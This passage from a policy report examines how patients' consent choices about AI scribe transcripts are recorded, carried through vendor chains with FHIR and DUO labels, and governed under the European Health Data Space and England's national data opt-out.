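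The two Australian projects lasted only a few years. CHRIS has run for much longer, but nearly all its participants accepted data sharing from the start, and they were not deciding whether a company could use conversations with their doctors to build its next product. A low rate of change in CHRIS doesn't show that patients would be equally content in a vendor chain.

### What it costs to keep track of choices

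For *Ethical, Legal and Practical Concerns of Implementing New Forms of Consent*, Wiertz and Boldt (2023) interviewed 13 medical researchers, health IT specialists, data protection officers and patient representatives in Germany in 2022, when the country's university hospitals were introducing a standard broad consent form. The interviewees thought that managing broad consent was only slightly less work than managing tiered consent, although it is supposed to be much less work because everyone agrees to the same thing.

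The form already contains several yes-or-no options, and hospitals can add modules of their own. It also changes over time, so one patient may have signed version 1.6D and another version 1.72, with different permissions. A hospital has to track this before it can release anything. Several interviewees said that this was impossible on paper and that small projects could not afford to develop the software. Hospitals also had no smooth procedure for withdrawals. Once a hospital has a system that can do these things for broad consent, adding a few more choices should cost relatively little.

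Staff time is also a large expense, though the right materials can reduce it. CHRIS staff initially spent about 20 minutes explaining the study to each participant. After the study introduced a film, they needed about five minutes and thought participants understood more. For 10,000 participants, that would save 2,500 hours. Kaye and colleagues accept that hospitals and biobanks would have to pay for the platform, its content and staff training, but they expect easier recruitment to offset the expense in the long run.

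The German form also shows that the people who draft a consent form decide which choices patients get. Patients can refuse to let their data go to countries without EU-approved data protection, but they can't separately refuse to share it with companies, even though companies particularly worried the patient representatives. An earlier version had excluded industry, and one data protection officer recalled researchers complaining that they could hardly use data collected on those terms. Cooperation with companies later became a fixed part of the form.

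### Fatigue and the choice of defaults

The most common objection to frequent requests is that people stop reading them. Ploug and Holm call this routinisation, where agreeing or refusing becomes a habit and consent no longer protects anyone. If the hospital with 20 AI tools offered "ask me each time" and each vendor proposed three new uses a year, a patient who chose that setting for every tool would get 60 requests a year, more than one a week.

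Kaye and colleagues reply that dynamic consent doesn't force anyone to answer repeated requests, because people can still give broad consent or take a break. Ploug and Holm's app also showed users roughly how many requests their settings would produce and how much those settings would limit research. Mascalzoni and colleagues say that fatigue has not been a problem in CHRIS. But CHRIS controls how many requests its participants get, and no single organisation does that for a patient whose hospital buys from 20 vendors.

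A hospital could also ask patients about only a few sensitive uses, such as commercial products, and set defaults for the rest. However, defaults strongly influence patients' choices. Kim and colleagues randomly gave patients either an opt-in or an opt-out form. Patients with the opt-out form were more willing to share each of the 59 items in the study. Splitting the menu into more detailed items made much less difference.

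*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), a review of studies on the reuse of health records, includes an Australian study that tried both methods with parents to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. Only 21% opted in, but 95.6% stayed in when inclusion was the default. Most of these parents probably had no strong view, so the researchers' choice of default decided whether they took part.

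One fair way to set a default would be to follow what most people choose when they have to answer. In the Australian screening project, that would mean yes for universities and no for companies. A default of yes could not count as consent under the GDPR, so a European hospital would need another legal basis for those uses. A default of no is legally simpler but leaves out people who would have agreed if asked.

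### Who gets left out

De Man and colleagues found that people who opt in are more likely to be men and to have higher incomes and more education than those who don't. Digital collection can add to this bias. Song, Ashton and colleagues (2025) report in *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices* that participants who share data from their own fitness trackers with All of Us, a large American research programme, are more often white, better off and college-educated than its participants as a whole. A scribe trained mostly on such patients might work less well for others.

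Some people can't use an app. Of the 1,000 Danes whom Ploug and Holm invited, 188 had no smartphone or tablet. Older participants in CHRIS were less comfortable with its website, so participants can also change their choices by phone and get help in person. Kaye and colleagues suggest that a carer or relative could use the interface on a patient's behalf. These measures work, but they require staff, and one reason for using an app is the hope of saving staff time.

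Opt-out defaults reduce the bias by including people who don't respond, but this means using data from some who never noticed the question. A developer could instead specifically recruit patients from the missing groups. Wiertz and Boldt argue that other measures may address such problems of justice better than the choice of consent model.

### Whether choices shift the burden to patients

A long list of consent options can also shift responsibility from the companies to the patient. If her transcript ends up in a product she dislikes, the hospital can say that she left the box ticked. Patients with time and confidence will find the dubious uses and opt out, while other patients' data will still be used for them.

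Letting patients delegate decisions would relieve some of this pressure. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review of earlier studies, cites one in which 85.9% of participants accepted that regional ethics committees could decide how researchers used their blood samples. If the hospital had a patient committee, its menu could therefore include "let the patient committee decide". This is still broad consent, but the patient chooses it over other options.

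Delegation doesn't help with uses that no patient should have to guard against. CHRIS participants choose within limits that the study sets for everyone. A hospital could similarly forbid its vendors from selling identifiable transcripts or using them for advertising, regardless of what a patient selects, and offer choices only about uses on which reasonable people disagree.

### Why no model wins outright

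In their 2022 comparison of consent models, Wiertz and Boldt trace much of the disagreement to five ethical concerns: self-determination, medical progress, democratic participation, justice, and trust between patients and researchers. A model that does well on one can do badly on another. For example, asking people about every study gives them the most control but slows research, while broad consent speeds research but gives them less control. Tiered and meta consent are compromises, so they draw criticism both from those who want more control and from those who want faster research.

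The other concerns do not line up with either side of this conflict. A dynamic platform might build trust by telling patients what researchers found, but exclude those without internet access. Democratic participation depends less on the consent model than on who decides which choices it offers. Mikkelsen and colleagues, who defend broad consent, object that any list of categories reflects somebody's values. Wiertz and Boldt answer that patients could always choose to decide study by study, though this would take more work, or that the public could help write the categories.

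They conclude that the right model depends on the setting. People can reasonably accept less specific consent where data protection is strong, anti-discrimination laws work and researchers respect agreed limits. By this reasoning, a patient in a vendor chain needs more specific choices than a biobank donor, since she often has no committee or public register to rely on. But those choices are also harder to carry out, because so many companies have to follow them.

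### What the models do for the five conditions

| Condition | Tiered consent | Dynamic consent | Meta consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A little better, if the categories are concrete | Better, if people read the updates | Better for uses she asks to hear about |
| A real choice | Better: she can refuse one use and accept another | Better, with time to decide at home | Better, and she controls how often she has to decide |
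| Specificity | Better, but only as precise as the categories | Good, if she gets a request for each new use | As specific as she wants |
| Transmission | Unchanged | Works only in systems connected to the platform | Works only in systems connected to the platform |
| Effective withdrawal | Largely unchanged | Easier to request; stops new uses in connected systems | The same as for dynamic consent |

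The biggest improvement is in real choice. Kaye and colleagues point out that many biobanks offer only complete withdrawal, so a participant who objects to one study has to leave them all. With a menu, she can refuse that study and stay in the others. The Australian couples who had asked the screening project's staff about data before filling in the menu said yes to 26.3% of its questions, compared with 65.8% for everyone who answered. They still took part in the screening.

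None of these consent models can remove a patient's transcript from an AI model that a company has already trained. Recording her choice carefully also doesn't ensure that it reaches every company. *Development of the authentication and authorization processes for the iAgree portal* (Soohoo, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes a website under development where patients can manage their research choices for several American health systems at once. To link her records, a patient signs in to each hospital's own portal. The team has installed the system at three health systems and tried it with test patients. The website would spare her from filling in a separate menu at each hospital, but a scribe vendor's annotators would still need their own way to receive her answers and a reason to follow them.

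## Attaching permissions to data and enforcing them downstream

The patient in the example ticked a box refusing commercial training. If the hospital scans her form into the chart as a PDF, a person can read her answer but the vendor's software probably can't act on it. For her refusal to reach every holder of her transcript, the hospital and the companies would have to do five things:

1. Record her choice in a form that software can process.
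2. Bind it to the transcript, so that anyone with a copy can find out what she chose.
3. Check it before each use.
4. Pass on any change to everyone who has a copy.
5. Keep proof of what she chose and of what each company did with the data.

### Recording the refusal in FHIR

Many hospitals exchange records using Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a data standard from the international standards body HL7. FHIR's standard format for consent, the Consent record, can simply record who agreed to what and when, with the signed form attached. It can also contain rules for software to apply: a base rule that permits or denies access, and exceptions that depend on the purpose, the recipient, the type of data or the date.

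HL7 also publishes a list of codes for purposes. In July 2024 HL7 added codes for AI, and the list now includes MLTRAINING, for training machine learning models. Moehrke, in *John Moehrke Consent About AI*, shows how a patient could refuse that purpose. The guide is experimental, and Moehrke offers it as a discussion starter without HL7's endorsement. The refusal takes two lines, roughly like this:

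```
provision.type = deny
provision.purpose = MLTRAINING
```

These lines block more than the patient refused, because the list has no code for commercial use, so they would stop the hospital from training a model for its own use. The hospital could limit the refusal to the scribe vendor by adding a line that names it, but she refused commercial training by anyone, and the hospital can't name companies that don't have her data yet. It could deny training to everyone except itself, but that would shut out a university she might have been happy to help. FHIR also lets a hospital create its own code when nothing on the list fits, but another company's software would not recognise it.

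The position of MLTRAINING in the list could cause a different mistake. HL7 places it under "healthcare operations", and each code in the list also counts as an instance of the code above it. If a hospital's standard consent record permits treatment, payment and operations, software that follows the hierarchy would also permit training, even for patients who have never heard of it, unless their records deny it separately and the denial takes priority. Draft guidance from HL7 includes a setting that makes denials override permissions. The list doesn't determine whether HIPAA treats model training as part of a hospital's operations, but a programmer who relied on it could unknowingly write software that does.

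The format is also still developing. In the current published version of FHIR, Consent is a trial standard at maturity level 2, on a scale that goes up to 5 before a part of the standard becomes normative, or stable. HL7's *Resource Consent*, the draft of the next version, marks it as normative. Even then, a hospital might have to send the record through a system that uses a narrower version of the format. One American version, HL7's *Da Vinci Health Record Exchange (HRex)*, doesn't allow consent records to limit disclosure by purpose, so it could not carry her refusal. *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)*, from IHE, another health IT standards body, has a field for purpose but is still in trial implementation.

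### Labelling datasets with the Data Use Ontology

Researchers who share genetic data usually label a whole dataset instead of each person's record. The standard vocabulary for these labels is the Data Use Ontology (DUO) from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH). *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) describes its 25 terms. Some terms set a broad permission, such as "health or medical or biomedical research", and others add restrictions to it.

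The definitions published by GA4GH include three restrictions that come close to what the patient wanted:

| Label | What it means | How it differs from her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial use only (DUO:0000046) | Companies may use the data for research but not for commercial purposes | Bars other commercial uses too, and leaves open whether a company's research model may later become a product |
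| Not for profit, non commercial use only (DUO:0000018) | Only non-profit organisations may use the data, and only non-commercially | Bars companies from research that she never refused |
| No general methods research (DUO:0000015) | Nobody may use the data to develop software or algorithms | Bars universities and the hospital from training models |

She refused only commercial model training, but combining the first and third labels would bar all commercial use and all algorithm development. Leaving out a restriction is no safer, because DUO's broadest research permission, "general research use", expressly includes developing algorithms.

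Lawson and colleagues deliberately left out complex combinations because people have to apply the labels correctly. In *Getting your DUCs in a row*, Jeanson, Gibson and colleagues (2024) describe Digital Use Conditions, a more flexible format that lets a dataset's owner mark each condition as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They tried letting users link conditions with "and" and "or", but dropped the feature because it caused considerable confusion. They consider perfect interpretation by machines unrealistic.

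A clear permission code doesn't help much if the consent form was unclear. Lawson and colleagues report that some access committees read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others read it as excluding commercial purposes, no matter who pursues them. Two archives could therefore give the same company different answers about the same patient's data, and these readings can also change over time.

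Labels for whole datasets are also poorly suited to recording one patient's refusal. If she is one of 10,000 people in a dataset, its owner can either leave her out or apply her restriction to everyone. Digital Use Conditions lets the owner mark a restriction as applying to "part of asset", but software still needs a way to identify that part. *‘CTRL’* describes a test of a more precise method, in which an Australian consent platform attached DUO codes to each individual's data.

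### How the permission gets separated from the data

If the hospital finds a code that fits, it can put the code inside the transcript file as a label, or keep the patient's choice in a central register and add a reference to the file. A label travels with the file but goes out of date when the patient changes her mind. The register stays current, but everyone who holds the file needs a connection to the register and permission to read it. HL7 warns that software should not assume it may follow a consent record back to its source. The record can itself be sensitive because, for example, a refusal to share psychiatric notes reveals that such notes exist.

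Routine data handling can separate patient data from its permissions or leave those permissions out of date. An engineer who copies a folder of transcripts may not copy the consent records, which are often in a different database. If the consent labels are inside the files, the copies keep the patients' choices as they stood when the files were copied, and a later withdrawal updates only the original files.

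Converting the transcript to another format can accidentally remove the label. A FHIR record has a field for restrictions, but the plain text files that developers often use for training don't. Health data formats differ too. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to labelling health data that AI has produced or altered, does not yet support two older HL7 formats.

A developer that merges a restricted data collection with an unrestricted one and keeps only the unrestricted label loses the record of every refusal in the restricted collection.

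De-identification removes the name or number that connects the transcript to the patient's entry in the register. A label such as "no commercial training" doesn't identify the patient, so the vendor could leave it on the de-identified file to preserve her original refusal. But if a patient who had agreed to training later withdrew, nobody could find her transcript to change its label unless the hospital had kept a code linking it to her entry in the register.

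Provenance records, which note where a file came from, who changed it and when, could repair some of these breaks. HL7 recommends using FHIR's format for these records to track changes to a consent and store the signatures. *Controlling AI in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post from a member of HL7's security group, describes a standard from the Data & Trust Alliance that tags whole datasets with their origin and the licence terms for using them in AI. If every company wrote a provenance record each time it copied, converted or merged a file, the hospital could trace a transcript forward to all its copies, but it could not trace copies past a company that failed to write one.

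### How small losses add up

Suppose her refusal has to pass through six hand-offs: from the form to the hospital's record system, then to the vendor, the annotation contractor, the team that builds the training dataset, the dataset's next owner, and a developer. If each hand-off honours a refusal 95% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that it survives all six is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, or about 74%.

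The chain would lose about 265 of every 1,000 patient refusals. For 95% of refusals to reach the end, each hand-off would have to pass them on about 99.1% of the time.

The 95% is an assumption, and real failures are unlikely to be independent. If all six companies used the same export tool and it dropped the label, they would all fail together. The calculation also assumes that her transcript passes through the whole chain. If the hospital or the vendor removes it at the start, the later companies have nothing to misuse, which is much safer than relying on six organisations to respect a label.

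A study of software licences suggests that 95% could be too high for some hand-offs. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, to applications that use them. In 35.5% of these transfers, the application replaced restrictive licence clauses with more permissive terms. If one of the six hand-offs lost refusals at that rate and the other five each passed on 95% of them, about half of all refusals would survive (0.645 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.50).

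Often there is no label in the first place. Hassan (2026) reports in *Don't Trust the Label* that 65.0% of models and 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag. These figures show how often labels are missing when nobody has to check them. They don't estimate how often health companies ignore patients' permissions, because the licences cover public files and mostly concern copyright.

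### Refusals lost in web-scraped training data

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with consent. It examines parts of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web that developers use to train AI models. Each image's owner puts it on a web page, and a host, often a different company, stores the file. The dataset's curator publishes the file's address and caption, and developers download the image from that address.

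The curator did not publish the address of the page where each image appeared, so a developer often can't find the terms the owner set. Among the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, content delivery and hosting companies accounted for about 46% of the samples. A developer can learn little from those companies' terms about what an image's owner wanted.

Even so, Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the samples from those 50 domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, the automatic copying of their content. They also estimated that about 122 million samples in the full collection have a copyright notice. Most of the notices they found were in the files' technical data, and the rest were in captions or in the images themselves. Few samples had a notice in more than one place, so a developer who checked only the captions would miss more than nine in ten of the samples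 with notices.

Later refusals did not reliably reach developers either. Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers to stay away. The images came from Common Crawl, a web archive that follows these requests, but about 314,000 of the samples that Lee and colleagues checked came from sites that now bar its crawler completely. The researchers suspect that these sites added the ban after Common Crawl had archived them. The collection still directs developers to these images, and the download tool can get past bans that apply only to named AI crawlers because it does not identify itself as an AI crawler by default.

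Early in the chain, permissions should be easier to attach and enforce for health data than for scraped images. A scraper usually has no relationship with an image's owner, whereas a scribe vendor has a contract with the hospital, and a regulator can fine it for misusing PHI. The hospital also knows which patient each transcript belongs to, so it can ask her directly instead of leaving companies to infer her wishes from a website's terms. The terms Lee and colleagues studied were often set by a host and may not reflect what the person in a photograph, or even its owner, wanted. Transcripts also start out in a restricted system, whereas the images were already public.

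The comparison holds better further down the chain. Much like the developer with a CommonPool image, the buyer of a de-identified dataset has the content but no contact with the person it came from and no record of the terms under which she gave it.

### An architecture that checks each use

Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, propose a system for Europe that would cover all five steps. It has three stages:

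1. **Consent administration.** The patient proves who she is with the EU's planned digital identity wallet and makes her choices in an app. Software turns them into a FHIR Consent record, saves it in a consent store and writes a fingerprint of it to a blockchain.
2. **Consent decision.** When someone asks to use her data, a decision service checks that the record is genuine and that she has not revoked it. It compares the request with her choices and with any official permit, then issues a digital token that permits the use, denies it or sets conditions.
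3. **Consent enforcement.** A secure processing environment, a controlled system where approved users analyse data without taking the records away, checks the token before the analysis can run. It also logs what users do and applies later withdrawals to new uses.

A blockchain is a shared list whose entries are very hard to alter, because many organisations hold copies and each entry depends on the ones before it. That makes it good evidence that a consent record existed on a certain date and has not changed since. But if the record itself were on the blockchain, the patient could not have it erased, even though the GDPR may give her the right to that.

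Phuyal and colleagues would therefore keep the record in an ordinary database and put only a hash on the blockchain. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. Once the consent store deletes the record, the hash alone does not reveal what she chose, but it may still allow someone to guess. A form with five yes-or-no questions has only 32 possible sets of answers, so anyone who knew the other details in the record could calculate all 32 hashes and see which matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, and deleting that number with the record, would prevent this. Phuyal and colleagues say their design reduces the conflict with erasure but does not fully remove it.

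The blockchain also can't prove that a company followed the patient's permissions, because it records only what the participating systems report. A developer that trains a model on an old copy of her transcript has no reason to report it.

Phuyal and colleagues describe other obstacles. Many health systems still store consent as PDFs or free text, and few research systems have software that turns a patient's choices into access rules. Digital identity systems differ between countries. The GDPR doesn't specify how a withdrawal should reach downstream users, or what should happen if a model has already been trained on the data. Building the system would be expensive, and patients without digital skills could lose out. Their article is a legal and conceptual review with no empirical data, and the pilots they mention are small. The system also relies on institutions that the EU's new health data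 law will introduce mostly from 2029, and consent would not be the legal basis for many large research uses under that law.

Their design suits research data better than it suits an AI scribe. If a vendor applied to train a commercial model inside the secure environment, the decision service would find the patient's refusal and deny the request. But a scribe vendor already has the patient's transcript, because it needed her words to write the note, and it can open its own files without a token.

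### How far existing systems reach

DUO is in use, but less widely than the total number of labelled datasets suggests. Lawson and colleagues counted more than 200,000 in February 2021, but 203,900 of them belonged to a Japanese biobank network that counts each sample as a dataset. The other six organisations with figures had 2,544 between them.

These labels mainly help researchers find data and help committees decide who gets them. The European Genome-phenome Archive shows the codes on each dataset's page to "advise any would be requestor", according to EGA's *Data Use Ontology*. The Broad Institute, an American research centre, also uses the codes to assess requests in its DUOS software. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes how an algorithm compares a dataset's codes with those on a researcher's request and is meant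 to reach the decision a human committee would. In an evaluation that Lawson and colleagues cite, DUO could express about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined. This coverage is good for recording permissions and checking them before access is granted, but a researcher who then downloads the data could still use them for another purpose.

### What software can enforce and what it can't

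While the transcript stays in a system the hospital controls, software can enforce a refusal quite well. *Controlling AI in Healthcare* describes how this could work for training. The hospital gives the MLTRAINING purpose only to users it has approved to train models. The system checks each patient's consent before releasing her data and logs the request. If she withdraws consent, the next request for her data fails.

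Even this depends on users giving their true purpose. Moehrke acknowledges this and points out that other health data systems rely on the same trust. A vendor could request a transcript to write a note and then keep it for training. The hospital's log would record a legitimate request but not what happened afterwards.

The hospital can encrypt the transcript in transit, sign its permission label so that tampering shows, and require audits. But a company that can read the transcript can also save the text without the label, and no code attached to the transcript can prevent that. The hospital therefore depends on the company's conduct. Contracts and penalties give companies reasons to comply, and most may well do so.

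Moehrke suggests a strict rule under which a hospital never releases data on a condition that it can't trust the recipient to enforce. If a patient allowed training only on de-identified data, for example, the hospital would not send her named transcript to a vendor for training unless it had good reason to believe that the vendor would de-identify it first.

A hospital can't apply the same caution to the note, since a cloud-based scribe has to receive the patient's words. It could require the vendor to delete each transcript once the doctor has signed the note. A vendor that wanted transcripts for training would then have to request them from the hospital's system, which would check each patient's choice. The hospital would still have to trust the vendor or an auditor to confirm that the transcripts had been deleted.

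## Public permits, secure environments and opt-outs

A country can keep health records in controlled systems and let a public authority decide who may use them and for what, instead of relying on every company to respect a label. Patients aren't asked for consent first, but they can usually object. The EU has passed a law that will introduce such a system from 2029, and England already has a version.

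### The case for using records without asking

Patients already benefit from the records of earlier patients. A doctor may know that one blood pressure drug causes more falls than another only because somebody counted the falls in those records. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) argue that patients have a duty in return to contribute to the common purpose of improving care. This duty can cover a study that only uses existing records, but a trial that exposes patients to extra risk still needs their consent.

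Larson, Magnus and colleagues (2020) reason similarly about medical images in *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence*. Once a scan has been used for the patient's care, they regard it as a kind of public good that should help future patients, with hospitals and AI developers as its stewards. Developers could then use de-identified scans without each patient's consent, but it would be wrong for a hospital to sell one company exclusive access. The argument is harder to apply to a scribe's recordings because they contain whatever patients told their doctors in confidence, which can include details about a marriage that an X-ray would not show.

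In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) compare sharing records to an easy rescue, such as pulling a drowning child out of a shallow pond and getting muddy clothes. They estimate a 0.02% chance each year that a breach at an American health provider exposes a given patient's record, or about 1% over 50 years. They propose that ethics committees allow minimal-risk uses without consent by default, and that a national or state authority be able to grant exemptions for riskier uses.

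They also worry about consent bias, which distorts results when the people who agree to take part differ in relevant ways from those who don't. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a complication, and 40% of them agree to share their records, compared with 60% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients, the dataset would include 40 with the complication and 540 without it. The complication rate would appear to be about 6.9% (40/580), and a model trained on these records could underestimate the risk.

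Some older studies, collected in *Ethical issues in implementation research*, suggest that this can happen. When researchers asked for access to medical records, 67% of patients agreed in an American study and 61% in a British one. Most of the remaining Americans refused, while most of the remaining British patients never replied. In a trial that compared ways of inviting patients to a study of angina, 38% attended a clinic when they had to opt in, and 50% did when they could opt out instead. The opt-out group was in poorer health, so the opt-in invitation probably missed some sicker patients.

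Researchers can partly correct for such differences if they know how the missing patients differ, for example in age, but not reliably if nobody recorded the difference. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* describes a continuing dispute over how well statistical corrections work.

### Ploug's defence of consent

The philosopher Thomas Ploug, who helped develop meta consent, answers these arguments in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020). He argues that pulling a child out of a pond saves a life, while a study of health records may find nothing, or find something that never reaches patients. People have many other ways to prevent harm, such as giving blood or money. Ploug accepts that people have a general duty to help others, but thinks they may choose how to fulfil it.

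Ploug rejects the argument that the state may require people to share their health data because it may require them to pay tax. In Ploug's view, money is impersonal and can pay for anything, while a health record reveals things about a particular person and contributes directly to a particular study. Sharing the record therefore expresses support for that study's purpose in a way that paying tax does not.

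Ploug also disputes that the risk is minimal, because a privacy breach is only one possible harm. In studies Ploug cites, 12% to 15% of patients had withheld information from health staff because of privacy concerns. Research can also add to a group's stigma. One Danish study, for example, calculated how much more people with obesity cost the health system.

Consent is weak protection against stigma, however, because a study's findings also affect people who refused to take part. A public authority that can reject the whole study protects them better, provided it considers this kind of harm.

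Ploug's reply on consent bias is stronger. Bias can't create a duty to take part, and justifies compulsory participation only if it is common and likely to cause real harm in clinics. A difference between people who agree and people who refuse doesn't prove that the results are wrong. Ploug adds that ethics committees don't know individual patients' values, so they can't weigh a study's risks and benefits for them.

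Ploug uses "informed consent" to mean only that people get adequate information and a choice free of undue influence, and leaves open which model should provide this. An opt-out might come close to meeting this standard if it is well publicised, but not if most patients have never heard of it.

### How the European Health Data Space will work

The European Health Data Space (EHDS), created by Regulation 2025/327, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make them available for approved secondary uses. Each country must have at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, a company that wanted to train a model on hospital records would go through these steps:

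1. The company applies to an access body. It names the people who will use the data and describes the purpose, the expected benefit, the data it needs and its safeguards.
2. The access body decides within three months, which it can extend by another three. If it approves, it issues a data permit.
3. The hospitals hand over the data within three months, which the access body can also extend by three.
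4. The access body normally makes the data available within another two months, in a secure processing environment. It supplies anonymous data if they are enough for the purpose, and otherwise replaces names with codes.
5. The company's approved staff work inside the environment and can download only non-personal data. Within 18 months of finishing, the company must publish its results.

If every deadline is met, the process could take eight months, or 14 with both extensions. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be renewed once for up to ten more. After it expires, the access body has six months to delete the data from the environment.

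This approach is sometimes called data visitation, because the analysts go to the data instead of receiving a copy. It avoids many of the problems with permission labels, since a company that never has its own copy can't lose the label or quietly reuse the file. The environment must also log what users do and keep the access logs for at least a year.

Only public bodies can use the data for some purposes, including public health monitoring, policymaking and official statistics. Companies can apply to do scientific research, which expressly includes developing products and "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The research must contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or ensure high standards of care, medicines or devices, and it must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A company could probably get a permit to train a better medical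 scribe, but it would have a much weaker case for using medical records to make a general chatbot more fluent.

The regulation forbids using the data for advertising, developing harmful products, or making decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance or raising their premiums. It is less clear whether an insurer could train a model on some people's data and use it to set other people's premiums. The regulation's introduction opposes "any attempt" to use health data to increase premiums, so an access body would have good grounds to refuse access. Companies that break these bans, try to identify patients or take personal data out of the environment face fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also lose access for up to five years.

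If an access body grants a permit, the hospital must normally supply the data, even if it has promised its patients that no company would train on their records. The patient in the example could no longer rely on a hospital's refusal on behalf of all its patients and would have to opt out herself.

The rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, but not until 2031 for genetic data, clinical trial data and a few other categories. Countries must name their access bodies by 26 March 2027. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU law, reports that the European Commission took comments on draft technical rules for the cross-border network in September 2026.

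### What the European opt-out covers

People can opt out of secondary use under the EHDS at any time, without giving a reason, and can later reverse that choice. In one respect, this is much more reliable than a refusal on a hospital form, because the people who prepare the data can exclude a patient's record before any company sees it. The opt-out then doesn't depend on each company passing the refusal on to the next.

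An opt-out affects only permits issued after it, so a patient who opts out the day after an access body approves a project may remain in that project's data for ten years, or longer if the permit is renewed. An opt-out also works only if the patient's data can be identified in the dataset. A hospital that no longer needs to know whose data it holds doesn't have to keep identifying details just so that patients can opt out.

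A country may also pass a law giving some users access to the data of people who have opted out. These users must be public bodies with public health tasks, or others carrying out such tasks or working for a public authority. They must need the data for public health, policymaking, statistics or research of important public interest, and have no other way to get the data in time. A company could not use this exception to develop its own product, but it might be able to use it for work that a public authority had commissioned.

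In *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (2026), Misek, Bencze and colleagues note that countries may let people opt out of some uses and accept others, but don't have to. The patient in the example refused only commercial training, but if her country offered only a general opt-out, she would have to leave university research too. Her opt-out also would not automatically apply in another country, so a Belgian treated in France might have to opt out in both.

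Phuyal and colleagues expect consent platforms to play a supporting role in this system, helping people follow what happens to their data.

### Whether a trained model can leave the environment

A company that trains a model in a secure environment will usually want to export the model and sell it. The EHDS has no specific rule on exporting trained models. Its general rule is that users may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review what they want to download. Whether the company can export its model therefore depends on whether the model is anonymous, which is hard to establish because models can memorise parts of their training data.

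Staff who run secure environments are used to checking tables and charts. If a table shows that one person in a village has a rare disease, they can see the problem and remove the number. Nobody can check a model this way, because its billions of parameters have no readable meaning. In their work on secure research environments, Ritchie and colleagues describe models as a different kind of disclosure risk from ordinary statistics, with many unresolved issues, and say that checking them is work for specialists.

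It helps to plan for exporting a trained model before training starts. *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from the British research programme DARE UK, includes steps to take before and during a project. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes how one British research environment handles requests. There, several teams may have to assess a model, and moving it between two projects inside the environment counts as an export followed by an import.

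If the model passes, the access body has much less control over it. Privacy law may no longer apply to it, although other laws, such as those on medical devices and AI, still can. The EHDS bans on advertising and insurance uses might still apply, because the regulation's definition of electronic health data includes anonymised data. But a company could argue that a model's parameters are not health data.

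An access body could reduce this uncertainty by using its power to add conditions to a permit. It could, for example, allow a company to export a model only for writing medical notes, and require any buyer to accept the same limit. Or it could require the model to stay in the secure environment, where hospitals would send it their questions. This would give the body lasting control, but hospitals would have to send patient data to the environment every time they used the model, and their work would stop if the environment went offline.

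### Vendor data outside the permit system

The EHDS would leave most of an AI scribe's vendor chain unchanged. Writing a patient's note is part of her care, so the vendor needs no permit for it and her opt-out from secondary use doesn't apply. The regulation also doesn't change secondary use that organisations arrange by contract, so a hospital could contract with its scribe vendor to let it train on recordings without going to an access body.

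| Use of the patient's data | Does it need a permit? | Does the EHDS opt-out apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe writes her note | No | No |
| The vendor trains on her recording under its contract with the hospital | No | No, although the GDPR still applies |
| A company trains on records it obtains through an access body | Yes | Yes, for permits issued after she opts out |
| Another clinic uses the finished model for its patients' care | No | No |

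The vendor would still need a legal basis under the GDPR for its own training. With one, it could start at once instead of waiting eight months, and nobody would publish its plans. The permit system is therefore likely to attract companies that have no other route to the data, while vendors that already work in hospitals can avoid it. A hospital could stop its own vendors from doing so by forbidding them to train on its patients' data without a permit.

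A vendor that becomes a controller by developing its own products may also count as a health data holder under the EHDS, unless it is a very small company. It would then have to make any data that fall into the regulation's categories available to users who hold a permit. A patient's recording could therefore reach users whom neither she nor the hospital chose, although her opt-out would apply at that stage.

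### England's opt-out

England has had a national data opt-out since 2018. Patients can set it online or in the NHS App. According to NHS England's *National data opt-out*, the health service records the choice against the patient's NHS number and keeps it even after the patient dies. Health and adult social care organisations must apply the opt-out when they use confidential patient data for research and planning. NHS Digital, which used to run the service, said that where the opt-out applies, the patient's full record is removed before the data is released, and the recipient learns how many patients are missing.

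NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices* describes a separate choice, called a type 1 opt-out, that stops a general practice (GP) from sharing a patient's information for anything except her own care. A patient who wants to keep her records out of research may need both opt-outs, and many people probably don't know there are two. NHS England's *The opt out landscape and patient choice*, a report on a public consultation, calls the system complex and potentially confusing, and says it is unclear whether it works as people expect.

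Only a small share of people have opted out. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, refers to "the 3% (or the 5%)" who have done so. The two figures may reflect the two kinds of opt-out. Of the roughly 57 million people in England's health data, they would represent 1.7 to 2.9 million.

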